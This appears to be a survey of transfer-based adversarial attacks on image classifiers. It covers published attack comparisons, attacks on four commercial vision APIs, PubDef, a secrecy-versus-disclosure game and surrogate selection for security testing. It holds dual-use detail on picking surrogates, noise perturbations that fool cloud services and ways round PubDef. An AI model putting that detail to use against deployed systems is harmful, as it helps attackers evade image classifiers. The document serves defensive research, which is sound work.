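### Comparing published attacks by what the attacker knew

In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) sort an attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any defence. Within a category, they rank one piece of information above another if an attacker could compute the second from the first. The weights rank above the target's scores, because anyone with the weights can run the model. The scores rank above the label, which is the class with the highest score. Some pieces, such as the architecture and the scores, have no ranking relative to each other because an attacker can't compute either one from the other.

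This ordering shows when one attacker knows at least as much as another, but not how much the extra knowledge helps. To estimate that, Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 recent papers and compared the published results of nine attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the average success rates on undefended models. Unless otherwise noted in the table, attackers without weights or queries had at most a list of architectures the target might use.

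| What the attacker had | Attack | Dataset | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ATA | ImageNet | 100% |
| Weights | LGV | ImageNet | 97.1% |
| Labels from queries | MASSA | ImageNet | 99.5% |
| Training data and training procedure | BIA | ImageNet | 93.5% |
| Training data and training procedure | ATA | ImageNet | 79.7% |
| Training data and training procedure | LGV | ImageNet | 72.4% |
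| Weights and similar data | SSAH | CIFAR-10 | 99.96% |
| Training data, loss function and optimiser | AEG | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% |
| Exact architecture, similar data, loss function and optimiser | AEG | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% |
| Unrelated data and training procedure | BIA | CIFAR-10 | 47.2% |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that an attacker can largely make up for not having a model's weights if he has the training data and knows how the developer trained the model. They add that most papers on transfer attacks assume the attacker knows the training procedure without stating that assumption.

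Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge that the comparison is rough. BIA could change every pixel by about 10/255, ATA could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, and the LGV paper didn't give a budget for these results. The attacks often had different targets. Several papers also left out their targets' error rates on clean images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum took figures from other papers. MASSA's attacker, who saw only labels, did better than LGV's attacker, who had the weights, and that difference must come from the methods, budgets or targets.

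Transfer looks less effective when each attack's results are compared with and without access to the target's weights. Without the weights, LGV's success rate was 25 percentage points lower and ATA's was 20 points lower, although the targets differed here too. Only the best transfer attack came close to the white-box results. LGV's success rate also ranged from 45.4% on one architecture to 89.6% on another, so the average doesn't show how much its success depends on the target.

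The evidence that data matters is similarly thin. The 47.2% rate comes from one attack on one custom-built model. The two AEG results are a closer comparison. Against a ResNet-18, an attacker who had the exact training data but only a list of possible architectures succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for one who knew the exact architecture but had only similar data. This suggests that the exact data helped more than the exact architecture, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider the 87.0% figure unreliable because the AEG paper gives no clean accuracy for it.

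For defended models, they found one transfer attack to compare, AEG, tested on five CIFAR-10 models. They report an average success rate of 47.5%, but the five rates they list average 42.5%. White-box attacks on a different set of defended models averaged about 42%, so transfer again looks nearly as good on average, though AEG's success depended on the defence. It did well against four models that shared one type of defence. Against the fifth, which had standard adversarial training, it raised the error rate from 12.9% to 21.6%. The white-box attacks produced error rates of at least 33% on every model in their set. Keeping the weights private may therefore still make a large difference for a target with strong adversarial training.

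### Attacks on four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba (Aliyun) and Baidu without knowing the services' data, architectures or training methods. They made the adversarial examples entirely on their own surrogate models.

The researchers trained surrogates to recognise objects, using about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and to tell men from women, using 10,000 photographs of faces. They varied the surrogate's architecture and depth, whether it started from a pretrained model, whether its training included randomly transformed or adversarial images, and which of nine attacks they used. For each task, they altered 200 photographs with each of the 180 combinations and sent the resulting 36,000 images.

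Success was hard to define because a service may return several labels, and not the ones the surrogate uses. For example, it might label a photograph of a baseball "sports" and "sphere". Mao and colleagues looked at the labels each service returned for unaltered photographs and listed those they would accept for each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for the other services. They counted an attack as a misclassification if no acceptable label remained, and as a match if the service returned a label equivalent to the surrogate's wrong answer.

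The table gives average rates for ResNet surrogates over all settings. Google didn't offer gender classification.

| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

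These rates are far below the 84% to 98% seen in the 2016 tests on Amazon and Google, but the attackers in those tests could query their targets, which were simple digit classifiers.

Mao and colleagues stress that the rates are significantly above zero. But the rates also include errors on clean photographs, so differences between attacks are better evidence that the perturbations had an effect. The fast gradient sign method raised the misclassification rate for objects by about seven percentage points over an average setting.

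An attacker who chose the right attack method and surrogate model could do better still. Mao and colleagues estimated that, with VGG surrogates, the fast gradient sign method raised the misclassification rate by 20 percentage points over their baseline attack, and that using VGG-16 instead of VGG-11 added eight. Together, these estimates imply a misclassification rate of about 45% on Google and 29% on AWS. A real attacker would have had to choose the method and surrogate without seeing these results.

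Another test by Mao and colleagues casts doubt on how much the surrogates contributed. Without using gradients, they generated random patterns that raised or lowered every colour value by exactly 0.1, and kept drawing new ones until a pattern fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. Google misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%, all well above the averages in the table. Mao and colleagues conclude that the Euclidean length of a perturbation matters more than the largest change to any pixel. The result also suggests that many errors came from the services' sensitivity to heavy noise and had little to do with weaknesses they shared with the surrogate.

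### Laboratory findings that did not carry over

Mao and colleagues compared their results with earlier conclusions from laboratory tests. They confirmed that single-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones, and that attacks designed to find the smallest possible perturbation transferred poorly. Several other conclusions did not hold on the cloud services:

- **Simple surrogates work best.** Depth made no clear difference among ResNets on the object task, and VGG-16 did better than both shallower and deeper versions. This doesn't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who measured complexity by how much the loss varies, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers and weights.
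- **VGG networks are the only good surrogates for other architectures.** No architecture was clearly best across the services.
- **High-confidence examples transfer better.** This depended on how Mao and colleagues measured confidence. A larger gap between the surrogate's top two probabilities helped, but a larger gap between the raw scores from which it computes them often did not.
- **Targeted attacks almost never transfer.** The match rates of 3% to 10% were higher than expected. But a match only required the surrogate's wrong label to appear somewhere in the answer, even alongside the right one, so it was easier to achieve than a targeted attack in the usual sense.

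On the object task, pretraining made surrogates about five points more accurate and raised the match rate by about two points, but it lowered the misclassification rate by about two points. If pretraining simply made surrogates more like the targets, both rates should have risen. In slides on the study, Mao and colleagues conclude that it is extremely difficult to define similarity between models. An attacker who doesn't know the target therefore has no simple rule for building a good surrogate.

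Both the services and the attacks have changed since these tests. In 2026, Jia and colleagues achieved much higher success rates against closed models, so the 2022 rates are not an upper limit.

### When a failed attempt is costly

Whether a success rate of 20% worries a developer depends on what failure costs the attacker. Suppose success is worth G to him, failure costs him L, and the attack works with probability p. On average, attacking pays only if p · G is greater than (1 − p) · L, which means

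p > L / (G + L)

A spammer loses almost nothing when a filter catches a message, so he can profit even when p, the chance that an attack succeeds, is very low. An attacker who loses four times as much from a failure as he gains from a success needs p to be above 80% to profit on average.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat by ignoring the consequences of a failed attack. They give the example of someone who disguises himself to get past an airport's face-recognition system and would not accept even a 20% risk of detection. Average transfer rates are of little use to him, because he needs to know whether his disguise will fool that system. That depends on whether the target's decision boundary runs between the original image and the altered one. The boundary's position depends partly on the model's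 random initial weights, which he can't know.

To test how predictable transfer is, Katzir and Elovici first assumed an attacker who knew everything about the target except its weights. They trained one surrogate and 100 targets on MNIST, with the same architecture, data and training algorithm but different starting weights. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. In a similar test with 100 CIFAR-10 images and larger networks, the average was 36%.

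Examples made from the same image tended to transfer at similar rates, but the rates varied widely between images. In their slides, Mao and colleagues report a related pattern on the cloud services, where photographs that the surrogate had misclassified unaltered made better adversarial examples.

The choice of surrogate mattered too. Katzir and Elovici trained two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights and ran the same attack on both. Matching examples from the two surrogates had the same outcome on a given target 80% of the time, but mostly because both failed. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the outcomes agreed 27% of the time.

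These rates are low partly because the attack, a version of HopSkipJump, finds examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and such examples tend to transfer poorly.

The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that transfer was more predictable than Katzir and Elovici conclude. The share of targets that each example fooled averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With that average, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.48, which it would reach only if every example fooled either all the targets or none. Most examples must therefore have fooled nearly all the targets or hardly any, which is hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare. An attacker who knew everything except the weights could train several models of his own, try his examples on all of them, and submit only one that fooled nearly every model. He still wouldn't be certain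 of success, but he could reasonably estimate his chances.

That method works only if the attacker's models resemble the target. In another experiment, Katzir and Elovici tested the MNIST examples on 100 random forests instead of neural networks. The average transfer rate rose from 8% to 74%, but an example's success on the neural networks correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success on the forests. Hiding the learning algorithm made the success of these attacks much harder to predict, but did not make them less successful.

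Secrecy may therefore deter the person at the airport more than the spammer. An attacker who succeeds 8% of the time has a 90% chance of at least one success in 28 independent attempts. He would have to use different images, since examples made from the same image tend to succeed or fail together.

### Defending only against attacks from public models

A developer who can rely on secrecy to stop some attacks can train his model to resist the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for an attacker who downloads public models for the same task and uses them as surrogates. They assume that this attacker can't run an attack that needs many queries and can't train or fine-tune a model, perhaps because he lacks the data, expertise or money. The developer prevents white-box attacks by keeping the weights secret, and query attacks by limiting and monitoring queries.

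PubDef trains the target on ordinary images and on images altered to fool public models. It minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), y)

Here f is the target, x is an ordinary image with the correct label y, and xᵢ is the same image altered by attack i. Each attack pairs one public model with one attack method, and πᵢ is the weight given to it. Choosing one attack at random for each training step usually worked as well as more complicated schemes. The public models don't change during training, so the developer can make all the altered images in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that a typical training run with this method takes about half the computing time of ordinary adversarial training.

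The choice of public models mattered more than their number. Sitawarin and colleagues divided them into four types by training method: ordinary models, models trained to resist image corruption such as blur, models adversarially trained with a per-pixel budget, and models adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget. They used one of each type for CIFAR-10 and left out the Euclidean type for the other datasets because few such models were public. On CIFAR-10, omitting the corruption-resistant model reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7 percentage points, while training against all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point.

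They tested the result with 11 attack methods on 24 public models, or 264 combinations. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the combination that worked best against it.

| Dataset and defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
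| CIFAR-100, none | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, none | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef did better than adversarial training on all three datasets, both with and without an attack. It also resisted attacks it had not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks used in training and 88.6% under the strongest of all 264 attacks. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 70.6% compared with 63.0%. Attacking four public models at once didn't help the attacker on CIFAR-10.

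PubDef's protection depends on its assumptions about the attacker. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, a query attack reduced it to 55.2% with 100 queries per image and to 8.8% with 1,000. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 67.3% after 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to each input, an existing defence against query attacks, raised PubDef's accuracy under the query attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%. A developer who uses PubDef therefore also needs defences against these other attacks.

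The assumption that the attacker can't train a model is the most questionable. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could collect data, label it by hand or with the target's outputs, and train a private surrogate that might get around PubDef. They published their code, so an attacker with suitable data could train the surrogate with PubDef itself, but they did not report testing this attack. TransferBreaker, the similar defence for speech recognition, became much less effective when the attacker trained a surrogate with the same defence.

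### Whether to disclose a defence

A developer who keeps a model's weights secret may still announce that the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates usually work best against defended targets, and ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets, so the announcement could help an attacker choose a surrogate. They analysed this situation as a game.

The players are an attacker and a defender. The defender deploys either an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker uses either an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate, which the defender wants to keep low. If the defender keeps the choice of model secret, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. If the defender discloses it, the attacker chooses second, knowing which type of model was deployed.

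The table shows the payoffs on ImageNet for one attack, VNI-FGSM.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender discloses whether his model is ordinary or defended, the attacker uses a surrogate of the same kind. The attacker then gets 58.16% against an ordinary model and 36.41% against a defended one, so the defender chooses the defended model.

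A defender who keeps his choice of model secret can do slightly better by choosing at random. An attacker who expects a defended target will use a defended surrogate, which works a little less well against an ordinary model. The defender's best strategy is to deploy an ordinary model with a probability of 21.5%. The attacker then succeeds 36.07% of the time whichever surrogate he uses, which is 0.34 percentage points less than if the defender disclosed his choice.

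Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for nine attacks on two datasets. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure made the defender worse off by 0.18 points on ImageNet but no worse off on CIFAR-10. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, even when the defender reveals only whether he has a defence.

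Losses this small could easily change with a different selection of models. They also arise only because the defender discloses which model he has deployed. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses the best random strategy loses nothing by announcing the probabilities. The defender could therefore publish his policy of deploying an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, as long as he didn't reveal the result of each draw. Fenaux and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a defender who discloses must commit to one type of model.

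Secrecy protects a defended model more if the attacker wrongly guesses that it is undefended. On ImageNet, using an ordinary surrogate against a defended model would reduce the attacker's payoff from 36.41% to 30.01%. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake would reduce it from 29.47% to 15.68%. But an attacker who understands the game would use a defended surrogate most or all of the time, even without being told that the model is defended, so a developer can't count on this mistake.

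The game also covers only one fact about the target. Keeping other facts secret may protect it much more, as Suciu and colleagues found when they hid some of a malware detector's features from the attacker.

### Choosing surrogates for a security test

Developers measuring a model's risk can't test it with every surrogate an attacker might use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes using some surrogates that closely resemble the target and some that don't. If two surrogates share most of their weaknesses, testing with the second adds little, so a varied set should reveal more of the target's weaknesses for the same effort.

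Cox and Bunzel measure how closely a surrogate resembles the target with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same inputs through both networks and records how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two sets of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so Cox and Bunzel suggest treating a surrogate as similar if it scores at least about 0.55 and dissimilar if it scores at most about 0.35. They recommend using more than two surrogates, ideally five or more, with at least one of each kind. The tester would attack the target from each surrogate and use regression to estimate risk from the results.

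Unlike an attacker, the developer has the target model and so can calculate these scores. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments. They don't show that surrogates chosen this way reveal more weaknesses than the same number chosen at random, and they don't specify the regression or test its predictions. Their thresholds come from earlier measurements on convolutional networks and may not suit other architectures. They partly recognise this, since they advise developers to adjust the thresholds for each application. Mao and colleagues' result for pretraining is also a reason not to rely on one similarity score, because the same change to a surrogate made one kind of attack more successful and another less so.

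Cox and Bunzel would like developers to be able to estimate risk before training a model, but the method can't yet do this because CKA needs a trained network to compare. They leave a measure based on the architecture alone to future work. An estimate of the risk from real attackers would also have to account for how likely they are to use each surrogate, which a test with equal numbers of similar and dissimilar models doesn't show.
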